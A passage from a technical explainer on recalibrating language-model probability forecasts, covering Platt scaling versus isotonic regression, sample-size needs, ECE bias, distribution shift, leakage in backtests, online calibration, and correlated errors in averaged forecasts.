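Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models and by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three trained ones. AUROC barely changed. Before scaling, all four untrained models had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and afterwards they all had better ones.

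The gain is so large partly because the team balanced the test so that exactly half of the hypotheses were supported, and the untrained models' probabilities were too low on average. An offset corrects this kind of error immediately. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but worsened their discrimination.

Even for one model, the gain varied greatly between fields. Claude Opus 5 improved from 0.3376 to 0.2232 on the drug hypotheses and only from 0.2016 to 0.1971 on the genetic variants. A measured gain from recalibration therefore applies only to the kind of question it was measured on.

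After recalibration, GPT-5.6 Sol was about as well calibrated as the trained models. Its smoothed calibration error was 0.024, compared with 0.017 to 0.026 for the trained models. The Ibis0 classifier still had a much better Brier score because it was better at separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

### How many outcomes a correction needs

Suppose events that a model gives 90% really happen 70% of the time. An analyst who has seen n independent outcomes can estimate that frequency with a 95% margin of error of about

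1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 outcomes and about 3 with 900, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes. A hundred outcomes are enough to show that forecasts of 90% are far too high, but not to distinguish a true frequency of 70% from one of 75%. The margin is wider when events are linked, because linked outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

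Checking very high probabilities requires many outcomes. To show with 95% confidence that events forecast at 99% happen at least 99% of the time, an analyst needs about 300 such forecasts, and every one of the events must have happened.

These figures apply to one group of forecasts. Histogram binning estimates a separate frequency for every bin, while Platt scaling estimates two numbers from the whole record. If a map has k fitted numbers, the noise in them worsens the Brier score on new questions by roughly

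k × v / n

where v is the average of f(1 − f) over the forecasts. For bins this follows from the sampling error of each frequency, and for Platt scaling it is an approximation with k = 2.

The formula can account for isotonic regression's weaker result in the AIA test. Calibrated forecasts have an expected Brier score equal to v, so v is about 0.11 in that test. With 498 outcomes, noise would add about 0.0004 to the Brier score for Platt scaling and about 0.0031 for a map with 14 separate steps. The difference of 0.0027 is close to the observed gap of 0.0026 (0.1097 versus 0.1071). The calculation is only a rough guide because isotonic regression also fits the positions of its steps to the data.

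A correction is worth making when the calibration error it removes is larger than the noise it adds. The table shows the number of independent outcomes at which the two are equal, assuming v is 0.15 and the map has the right shape to correct the error.

| Typical calibration error | Platt scaling | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 30 | 150 |
| 5 points | 120 | 600 |
| 3 points | about 330 | about 1,700 |
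| 2 points | 750 | 3,750 |

At these sample sizes, the correction does not improve the forecasts on average, and getting 90% of the possible improvement takes ten times as many outcomes. A model that is typically ten percentage points off therefore needs about 300 resolved questions for a good two-parameter correction. If the model is only two points off, it is usually better to leave its forecasts alone.

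Some researchers start earlier than this. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* starts correcting a conventional statistical model's weekly stock-market forecasts after 104 outcomes, but its newer decision model's after only 26. An ordinary Platt map fitted to 26 outcomes would lose about 0.018 to noise if the forecasts were fairly near 50%. The paper's penalty on large parameters should reduce that loss.

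### Choosing between Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The best-known guidance comes from *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012), which tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on boosted decision trees, classifiers that combine many simple rules. The tests covered eight problems, with ten trials per problem, and the number of cases used for fitting doubled from 32 up to 8,192. Both methods reduced the average squared error. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression has fewer constraints and so more easily fits chance patterns in the data.

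The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, likewise warns against using isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 cases, also because of overfitting.

The threshold of 2,000 depends on the classifier. Boosted trees tend to produce S-shaped reliability diagrams, which suit Platt scaling unusually well. For several other classifiers, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression did somewhat better than Platt scaling with only 1,000 cases, probably because Platt's S-shaped curve didn't fit them. They also found that correcting neural networks, which were already well calibrated, made them slightly worse.

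Platt's original method has a further protection against overfitting. It replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets:

target for events that happened = (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2)

target for events that did not = 1 / (N₋ + 2)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of events that did and did not happen. With five of each, the targets are 86% and 14%, so recalibration cannot produce certainty even if every high forecast came true and every low one did not. With 500 of each, the targets are 99.8% and 0.2%, and the adjustment hardly matters.

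Small samples may be less adequate for forecasting than results on question answering suggest. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that 50 maths questions were often enough for a large improvement, but some of the initial errors were very large. On one hard set, isotonic regression with the full fitting set reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.622 to 0.064. Easier sets required more examples because a small random sample contained few confident mistakes.

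The team suggests oversampling questions that a model got wrong. This would provide more mistakes for fitting the map, but the sample would understate the model's accuracy, so the analyst would have to reweight it to restore the true proportions.

Isotonic regression often had the lowest ECE in these maths tests, but for the token probabilities of the answers, the team compared it with temperature scaling, which has no offset. They used full Platt scaling only for a different signal, the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was right. On that signal, Platt scaling had the lower ECE in eight of 15 comparisons and isotonic regression in six, with one tie.

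Which method does better also depends on the score. Shen fitted both methods to only 200 questions per task, and isotonic regression still had the lower ECE in 12 of 22 cases, against seven for Platt scaling. This is compatible with the older guidance, which used squared error. The Brier score penalises a map for giving the same probability to answers that differ in quality, but ECE doesn't, and isotonic regression did this often in Shen's tests.

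### Why measured calibration error is biased

Checking whether recalibration worked requires measuring calibration error before and after, but the usual measure, ECE, is biased upward. In a finite sample, the observed frequency in a bin almost never equals the true probability. ECE uses the absolute difference, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. As *V-ECE* (2026) explains, ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

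The table shows the approximate ECE that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have by chance, if its forecasts were spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Forecasts | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

For the 1,614 questions that Dai and colleagues used, the figure with ten bins would be about 0.025. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.034 after Platt scaling and 0.038 after isotonic regression. Both are not far above that figure, and the difference between them is no reason to prefer either method.

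Methods without bins have the same problem. The October 2026 study included a constant forecast of 50%, which was perfectly calibrated on its balanced test set. When the team resampled the cases to measure uncertainty, the 95% interval for its smoothed calibration error ran from 0.003 to 0.019, which excludes the correct value of zero.

Binning can also hide errors. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of 61% and 69% forecasts, but the events given 61% happen 69% of the time and those given 69% happen 61% of the time. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 65%, so the bin appears perfectly calibrated even though every forecast is off by eight points. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls this binning bias and distinguishes it from the statistical bias caused by limited data. More bins reduce binning bias but increase statistical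 bias. In simulations with known true probabilities, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins.

*V-ECE* proposes fitting a recalibration map on some of the forecasts and measuring how much it improves the score on the rest. A poor map corrects less of the error, so this estimate of the error tends to be too low. An analyst who computes both measures can see whether a conclusion depends on the direction of the bias.

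### Testing on questions outside the fitting set

The formula for noise also gives a rough estimate of the error from judging a map on the data used to fit it. Suppose an analyst fits ten bins to 100 outcomes from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, with v at 0.15. The map will appear to improve the Brier score on those 100 questions by about 0.015, because it has adapted to chance differences between the bins, but it will worsen the score on new questions by about the same amount. Leaving out one forecast at a time, as Alur and colleagues did, removes this error when the questions are unrelated.

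Choosing the best of several corrections is also a form of fitting. The AIA comparison contains eight corrected scores, and the lowest is probably low partly by luck. Fixing the slope in advance avoids this problem. An analyst with enough resolved questions can instead fit the candidate maps on the oldest questions, choose between them on a later group, and use the most recent group only once, to score the chosen map.

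## Does a correction hold for other questions and later dates?

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of 200 events. Half are budget votes, and 90% of those pass. The other half are ceasefires, and 50% of those hold. Overall, 70% of the events happen, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are 20 points too low for budget votes and 20 points too high for ceasefires. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An analyst who forecasts 90% for budget votes and 50% for ceasefires gets a score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.

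A single recalibration map can't achieve this improvement, because it gives every forecast of 70% the same corrected value. The model's apparent calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If ceasefires make up 80% of next year's questions, only 58% of the events forecast at 70% will happen, even though neither kind of event has become more or less likely.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) ranks three kinds of calibration from weakest to strongest: on average over all cases, within groups, and for each individual case. An ECE for a whole set of questions measures only the weakest kind.

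Comparing each group's average forecast with its base rate is not a sufficient check either. In the next table, the model forecasts 70% for half of the events in each group and 30% for the other half. The cells show how often the events happen.

| Stated probability | Budget votes | Ceasefires | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Average: 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

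The average forecast is right in both groups, and each stated probability matches its overall frequency, but all four combinations of group and stated probability are off by 20 points. These forecasts lack what *Predictions as statements and decisions* calls "calibration-cum-resolution", which requires forecasts to match frequencies for every combination of stated probability and known information.

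### Corrections for separate groups

An analyst can fit a separate map to each group, but each map is then fitted to fewer outcomes. With n outcomes in total, the noise from estimating a second frequency worsens the expected Brier score by roughly 0.2/n in the examples here. Separating budget votes from ceasefires improves the score by 0.04, which outweighs that loss after about five outcomes. If the groups had frequencies of 75% and 65%, the improvement would be only 0.0025, and separating them would help only with more than 80 outcomes.

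Dividing the questions further leaves fewer outcomes in each group, which quickly makes the measured frequencies less precise. Three topics, three time ranges and two models make 18 combinations. With 500 outcomes, each combination has about 28, and the margin of error for a frequency of 70% is 17 percentage points.

A compromise is to move each group's map only part of the way from a shared map towards its own. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* does this with the slope and offset of Platt scaling:

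group's final parameters = (1 − β) × shared parameters + β × group's own parameters, with β = n/(n + 50)

Here n is the number of outcomes in the group. If the shared slope is 1.0 and the group's own slope is 1.6, the final slope is 1.3 with 50 outcomes and 1.48 with 200. A group with no outcomes uses the shared map.

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adapts only the offset to the group. BLF is an agent that searches the web in steps and, after each step, rewrites a short summary of the evidence together with a probability. Its questions come from the nine sources in ForecastBench, which differ greatly. For example, the base rate is 99% for questions about whether a swimming world record will stand, 23% for whether conflict in a region will increase, and close to zero for whether it will increase tenfold. BLF's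 version of Platt scaling is

q = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b + δₛ)

where δₛ is an extra offset for source s. A penalty on the squares of the δₛ keeps them near zero when a source has few outcomes. An extra offset of −0.5, for example, would lower a source's forecasts of 70% to 59%.

According to the paper, the model tends to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from the statistical database DBnomics. Source offsets can correct this if it means that the probabilities are too high on one source and too low on the other, but not if it means that they are too extreme on one and too cautious on the other, because all sources share the slope a. Offsets wouldn't improve the forecasts in the table above, since both groups already have the right average. Budget votes would need a slope of about 2.6 and ceasefires a slope of zero.

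The measured gains were small. The paper reports them on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the prompt included the crowd's forecast and 1.48 when it did not. Adding source offsets raised the gains to 0.98 and 1.80, a difference of about 0.3 points in each case. For a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.09, gaining 0.3 points lowers the Brier score by about 0.002. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the paper's main model, recalibration brought no overall gain distinguishable from chance.

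Even these gains may be too high, because the cross-validation left out one record at a time and the 791 outcomes came from only 355 questions. The map for a 30-day forecast of a chess player's rating could therefore be fitted partly to the same player's 7-day and 90-day outcomes. Leaving out all of a question's records together would avoid this. To estimate how well the map works on a new source, an analyst would have to leave out a whole source.

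Fitting a correction separately for each group also requires past outcomes from that group. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, which fitted Platt scaling separately in three fields of biology, notes that the method can't be used for a new kind of experiment that has no results yet. The fields were still not equally predictable after correction. The seven models had Brier scores of 0.203 to 0.245 on the drug hypotheses and 0.165 to 0.209 on the hypotheses about which genes cancer cells depend on.

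### When the forecaster or the questions change

Corrections can last for some months if the forecaster and the type of question stay the same. Dai and colleagues fitted their corrections to questions that resolved by July 2025, and these still improved most models' forecasts on questions that resolved up to January 2026. Corrections lost more of their benefit when the set of questions changed. Platt scaling kept only about half of its gain when Alur and colleagues fitted it on a different benchmark from the one they tested it on.

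A map applies to a whole forecasting system, including the model version, the prompt, the search tools and the number of runs averaged. Changing any of these can change how often events forecast at 70% happen. For example, averaging ten runs usually produces less extreme forecasts than a single run, so a slope fitted to single runs may be too low for the average. An analyst should record these settings with every forecast and retest the map after any of them changes.

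A new tool can improve a model's forecasts on some questions and worsen them on others. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search, and compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price. Search improved every model's overall score but worsened the score in six of the 50 combinations of model and time point. On political questions, GPT-5.2's Brier score was 0.5% worse than the market's without search and 48% worse with it, while on macroeconomic questions search helped all ten models. The study gives no margins of error, and each topic had only 30 markets, so the individual figures are rough. It also measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a change this large is reason enough not to apply a correction fitted without search to forecasts made with it.

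The mix of questions often reflects where researchers found them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that Polymarket has many questions on cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold has personal ones, such as whether a user will go to the gym. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. A map fitted to all the questions would mostly describe the model's errors about conflicts.

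If only the base rate changes and the evidence for each outcome looks the same as before, the right correction is to add an offset to the forecast's log-odds equal to the change in the base rate's log-odds. When the base rate falls from 40% to 20%, this offset is about −0.98, and a forecast of 70% becomes 47%. If the model's ability to recognise likely events changes, the correction also needs a new slope.

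*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* simulated both kinds of change with conventional classifiers. In one simulation, the share of events that happened fell gradually from 95% to 5%. The original classifier became steadily less accurate, while a Platt map updated after every outcome adapted to the change. In another, the inputs moved so far from the training data that the classifier's predictions became the reverse of the truth, and the updated map corrected them by reversing them. On four real datasets, sorted to create a gradual change, refitting the map at intervals worked almost as well as updating it after every outcome.

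### Fitting in time order

To find out whether a correction will work later, an analyst has to fit it on earlier questions and test it on later ones. A random split puts questions from the same month in both halves. If an unexpected election result decided twenty of those questions, a correction fitted to ten of them will look good on the other ten, even though the next election may go differently.

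A map must use only outcomes that were known before the forecasts it corrects. If a question closed in June but resolved in August, a map for July forecasts can't use it. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* follows this rule with an expanding window, refitting the maps on all the outcomes known so far.

An expanding window keeps every past outcome, so its estimate lags when conditions change. Suppose the true frequency of events forecast at 70% falls steadily by ten percentage points over 1,000 outcomes. The average of all 1,000 is about five points above the current frequency. Averaging only the latest 100 reduces the lag to half a point, but the estimate then has a standard error of 4.6 points. The typical error is smallest, at about three points, with a window of about 350 outcomes.

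Early-resolving questions bias the record even when the analyst respects date order. BLF used questions from two ForecastBench rounds in late 2025. By April 2026, only about 100 of the roughly 250 market questions in each round had resolved and could be scored. ForecastBench's statistical questions run for up to ten years, but only the results after 7, 30 and 90 days were available. A correction fitted to this record has not been tested on questions that take longer to resolve, which may behave differently.

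Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset and 10% in another had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

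### How foreknowledge distorts a track record

Collecting outcomes in real time is slow, so researchers often run backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. Backtests risk foreknowledge, which means that information from after that date reaches the model through training or search.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model foreknowledge as a pull towards the outcome. If h is the forecast the model would make honestly, o is the outcome and w is the strength of the pull, the forecast becomes

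p = (1 − w)h + wo

If a forecast moves a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast h to the outcome o, its error shrinks from h − o to (1 − w)(h − o), so its Brier score falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − w)². Moving only half of the way lowers the score by 75%, and moving 0.3 of the way lowers it by 51%.

Foreknowledge distorts a recalibration map just as seriously. Suppose that events a model would forecast at 60% without foreknowledge happen 60% of the time. A pull of 0.5 towards the outcome raises the forecast to 80% for events that happened and lowers it to 30% for those that didn't. In the backtest, every event at 80% happens and no event at 30% does, so a fitted map moves 80% towards 100% and 30% towards 0%. The model has no foreknowledge of events that are still open, so the same map makes its forecasts for them far too extreme.

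Zhang and Stadie measured the effect by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text. The text included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy's Brier score improved by about 0.01 on questions with one such document and by 0.063 on questions with 64, but did not improve on questions with none. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest, so foreknowledge distorts the record most on questions where forecasts made without it are worst.

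A common check for foreknowledge compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, but a model legitimately knows more about the period just before the cutoff than about later months. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions that all resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061. The paper proves that no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish foreknowledge from the legitimate advantage of knowing more about the period near the cutoff.

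Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there suggests foreknowledge. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5, of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), using archived real-time forecasts from related models for comparison. In a separate test of five models that had scored better on older questions, they found no significant foreknowledge at the dates tested. But that test could miss effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model, and such effects could still be several times the 0.0064 that the AIA Forecaster gained from recalibration.

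Search can also reveal later information, even with a date filter. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020 and still got results about American politics, an association that mostly dates from the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Some pages carry an old date but contain newer text, and the search engine also ranks old pages using newer data.

BLF used several defences, including a date filter and a second model that removed suspicious pages. A third model later checked the remaining results and flagged only 1.5% of them. But the flagged results appeared in searches for 14 (18%) of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web. The check did not measure how much they changed the forecasts.

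### What online methods can guarantee

All the corrections so far assume that the future resembles the past in some respect. A separate line of research, which includes work by Foster and Vohra, drops this assumption. According to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), they showed that a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes are.

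The guarantee requires the forecaster to randomize. If it follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast is 50% or lower and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 points. Foster and Vohra's forecaster chooses at random between forecasts, and the opponent has to choose the weather without seeing which one it picked.

Suppose it has rained on two more of the 45% days than those forecasts implied, and on one fewer of the 55% days, so the errors are +2 and −1. The forecaster now picks 45% with probability 1/3 and 55% with probability 2/3, which balances the two errors (2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3). Rain would increase the error on the 45% days but reduce it on the 55% days, and dry weather would do the reverse. Whether or not it rains, the sum of the squared errors rises by about 0.4 on average, whereas an opponent who saw a forecast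 of 45% could raise it by 2.5 by making it rain. Because the errors grow this slowly, the average error per day shrinks towards a limit set by the spacing between the two forecasts.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the best possible worst-case error of such methods falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. The error falls faster, in proportion to 1/T, and the method needs no randomness if the forecaster may give a narrow interval such as 45–50% and the analyst uses whichever end is closer to the outcome.

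The result guarantees calibration only on average over the whole sequence, not for budget votes and ceasefires separately. It also doesn't guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the difference between calibration and discrimination with a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, because one of the hundred will be elected. A better-informed forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the others about 0.5%, and one of the favourites wins. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, since 20% of its 10% forecasts came true, but it has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

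To keep the information in a model's forecasts, an online method has to start from them. Online Platt scaling updates the slope and offset after each outcome. Its guarantee concerns regret, the difference between its total log loss and that of the best fixed Platt map chosen in hindsight. For maps with √(a² + b²) no larger than B, one version has a regret of at most

22B × log(BT)

on any sequence of outcomes, provided the original forecasts stay between 1% and 99%. With B = 2, the bound is 0.33 per forecast after 1,000 outcomes, which is nearly half the log loss of always stating 50%. After 100,000 outcomes it is 0.005. If even the best Platt map is poor, the method may be poor too.

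Calibeating, which Foster and Hart introduced, adds a second correction. It applies histogram binning to the updated forecasts, using only the outcomes known so far. According to *Proper Calibeating* (2026), the long-run result, apart from small error terms, is

new Brier score ≤ original Brier score − original calibration error

This guarantee is more useful than calibration alone because the new forecasts keep the discrimination of the original ones. If the original forecasts contained no information, calibeating could not add any.

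The simple version doesn't guarantee calibration on every sequence. A version that also randomises within each bin does, but its bound is loose. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* proves that this version's expected calibration error with ten bins is at most 0.25 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.07 after a million. In the experiments, both versions typically had a lower calibration error than online Platt scaling alone, and the simple version usually had the lowest error of all the methods tested.

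Forecasting questions also violate these methods' assumption that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. If each question takes six months to resolve, the forecaster has to make every new forecast without knowing the outcomes of forecasts made in the previous six months.

### Questions whose outcomes are distant or never observed

If nobody will know the outcome for years, an analyst can still check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. The simplest check is to ask the model for the probability of an event and, separately, of its negation, which should sum to 100%. The analyst can also compare the model's forecasts for paraphrases of the same question, or test whether the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

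*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measured inconsistency between forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A negation check counted as failed when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of these checks on questions from forecasting sites.

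Models with fewer violations tended to forecast better. A combined measure of inconsistency had a correlation with the models' Brier scores of 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 on questions written from news articles. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlation, at up to 0.92. For the negation check, the correlation was about 0.6 on the first set of questions and slightly negative on the second. Part of the correlation exists because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets, respectively.

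A correlation between models doesn't show that any one model is calibrated. A forecaster that always states 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks. So does one that states a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather every day in a place where it rains on half of all days. Consistency checks rule out some sets of probabilities but leave infinitely many wrong ones.

Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that put related questions to GPT-4o mini and adjusted the answers to make them consistent with each other. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other consistency checks or in accuracy against actual outcomes.

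Recalibration can make consistent forecasts inconsistent. A Platt map with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 turns forecasts of 70% for an event and 30% for its negation into 59% and 21%, which sum to 80%. Without an offset, the two still sum to 100%, but forecasts for three or more possible outcomes may not. A slope of √3 turns forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% for three candidates into 50%, 19% and 8%, which sum to 77%. An analyst can rescale the results to sum to 100%, but should then test the rescaled forecasts against outcomes, because the map was not fitted to produce them.

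Success on short-range questions is weak evidence of success on long-range ones, partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose a model gives an event a constant 2% chance each month when the true chance is a constant 3%. Over five years, the model's figure implies a 70% chance that the event happens, while the true chance is 84%. An analyst would need about 1,100 independent monthly outcomes to distinguish 2% from 3% reliably. The monthly chance may also change over five years, and a record of short-range forecasts can't rule that out. Paleka and colleagues have released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, but these checks can't measure calibration until then.

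Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election, can be scored only when the condition comes true. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns what would have happened, so the record covers only the conditions that occurred, and these may not be typical. A map fitted to ordinary questions may not work for conditional ones. Alexander reports that about a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but would not guess how good current models are.

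Even a calibrated conditional forecast may not show a decision-maker what effect a decision would have. The Democrats might win because the economy is already weak, in which case their victory would predict a recession without causing it. To measure causal effects, researchers would need to see the same situation with and without the election result. The institute is testing models on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe both outcomes. Whether calibration in such a game would carry over to real policies is unknown.

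## Why do correlated errors survive recalibration?

A recalibration map assigns the same corrected probability to all questions with the same stated probability, so it can't distinguish the questions on which forecasters made the same mistake.

Suppose several models each give an 80% chance that a company will meet a deadline, for 100 deadlines at different companies. For 20 of them, all the models rely on outdated press releases. Only 6 of those 20 companies meet their deadlines, compared with 68 of the other 80. Overall, 74% of the companies meet their deadlines, so a map fitted to a record like this changes 80% to 74%. The forecasts based on outdated releases go from 50 percentage points too high to 44, while the others go from 5 points too low to 11. The Brier score improves only from 0.196 to 0.192.

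An analyst who knew which forecasts relied on outdated releases could fit a separate map to each group, as with the budget votes and ceasefires, and get a score of 0.144. Without that knowledge, the analyst couldn't tell the groups apart from the numbers alone. Checking whether the models agree wouldn't help either, since they all state 80% every time.

Repeated runs of one model share errors because they come from the same training, and often from the same search results. Different models can share errors because they learned from much the same text. These shared errors limit how much an analyst gains by averaging forecasts. Outcomes can also be correlated, as when one election decides many questions at once, and this limits how much anyone can learn from a track record.

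### What averaging removes

For each question, let π be the best available probability, the one that a forecaster would state after using all the evidence that existed at the time. A forecast's error is then its distance from π. Suppose n forecasts have errors with a mean of b, a variance of s² and a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

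(ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²) / n² = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding the shared bias b gives the expected squared error of the average:

b² + s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging more forecasts shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)s²/n. Recalibration can remove the bias b if it is the same on every question. But the term ρs² comes from errors that all the forecasters share on a given question and that vary from question to question, so neither averaging nor recalibration removes it. A recalibration map can only reduce the effect of these errors by moving all the forecasts towards the base rate, as it did with the deadlines.

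The effective number of forecasts is the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 30 forecasts | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

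With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasts are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The formula leaves out the shared bias b, so a group with a large shared bias can be less accurate than you would expect from its effective number.

### Shared information and extremizing

How far to extremize an average depends on how much evidence the forecasters have in common. Five forecasters who start from 50% and each learn something that multiplies the odds by 1.5 will all state 60%. If they all read the same article, the combined forecast should still be 60%. If each has an independent piece of evidence, the combined odds should be 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

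In between, let w be the part of each forecaster's evidence, measured in log-odds, that all n of them share. The shared part should count once and each private part separately, so the right slope for the log-odds is

a = w + n(1 − w)

| Evidence that all five share | Right slope | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 64% |
| 50% | 3 | 77% |
| 0% | 5 | 88% |

The five forecasts are identical in every row, so a map that takes only their average gives the same output whether the right forecast is 60% or 88%. A slope fitted to past questions reflects the typical overlap in evidence on those questions, so it will be too steep when every run finds the same news article and too shallow when each finds a different one. In this simple model, the AIA Forecaster's slope of 1.73 for ten runs would be right if the runs shared about 92% of their evidence, though that slope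 may also correct for hedging by the individual runs.

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) works this out for a more general model, in which every forecaster has the same amount of information and every pair has the same overlap. The right amount of extremizing increases with the total information the group uses and, separately, with how much the forecasters' information differs. An earlier paper on the same kind of model, *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because their forecasts are very similar and probably already close to what someone with all the evidence would say. But superforecasters' median forecasts on ForecastBench improved with a slope of 1.72, so a group's skill alone does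 not determine the right slope.

Extremizing also magnifies shared mistakes. If one false report leads five models to output 80%, a slope of 1.73 raises the forecast to 92%.

### Linked outcomes

For 100 accurate forecasts of 70%, the number of events that happen has a standard deviation of about 4.6 only if the events are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation r, the variance of the count becomes

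100 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 + 99r)

With r = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 15, and the 100 outcomes give as much information as about nine independent ones (100/10.9). If only 50 of the events happen, the count is 1.3 standard deviations below the expected count, compared with 4.4 if the events were independent.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and each of 100 events has an 84.5% chance of happening if the first wins and a 55.5% chance if the second does. Before the election, 70% is the right forecast for every event, and the election gives any two outcomes a correlation of 0.1. But about 84 events will happen if the first candidate wins and about 56 if the second does, so the total will hardly ever be 70. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look about 14 percentage points off, whoever wins.

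A recalibration map fitted to these 100 questions reflects the result of the one election they all depend on. If the first candidate wins, the map raises a 70% forecast to about 84%, which will be far too high for later questions unrelated to that election. Collecting more questions about the same election hardly helps, because even 1,000 of them would provide less information than ten independent outcomes. If the 100 questions instead depended on ten unrelated events, with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.1 only within each group, they would provide as much information as about 53 independent outcomes. When a correction needs about 300 independent outcomes, the analyst should therefore estimate how many separate events the questions depend on.

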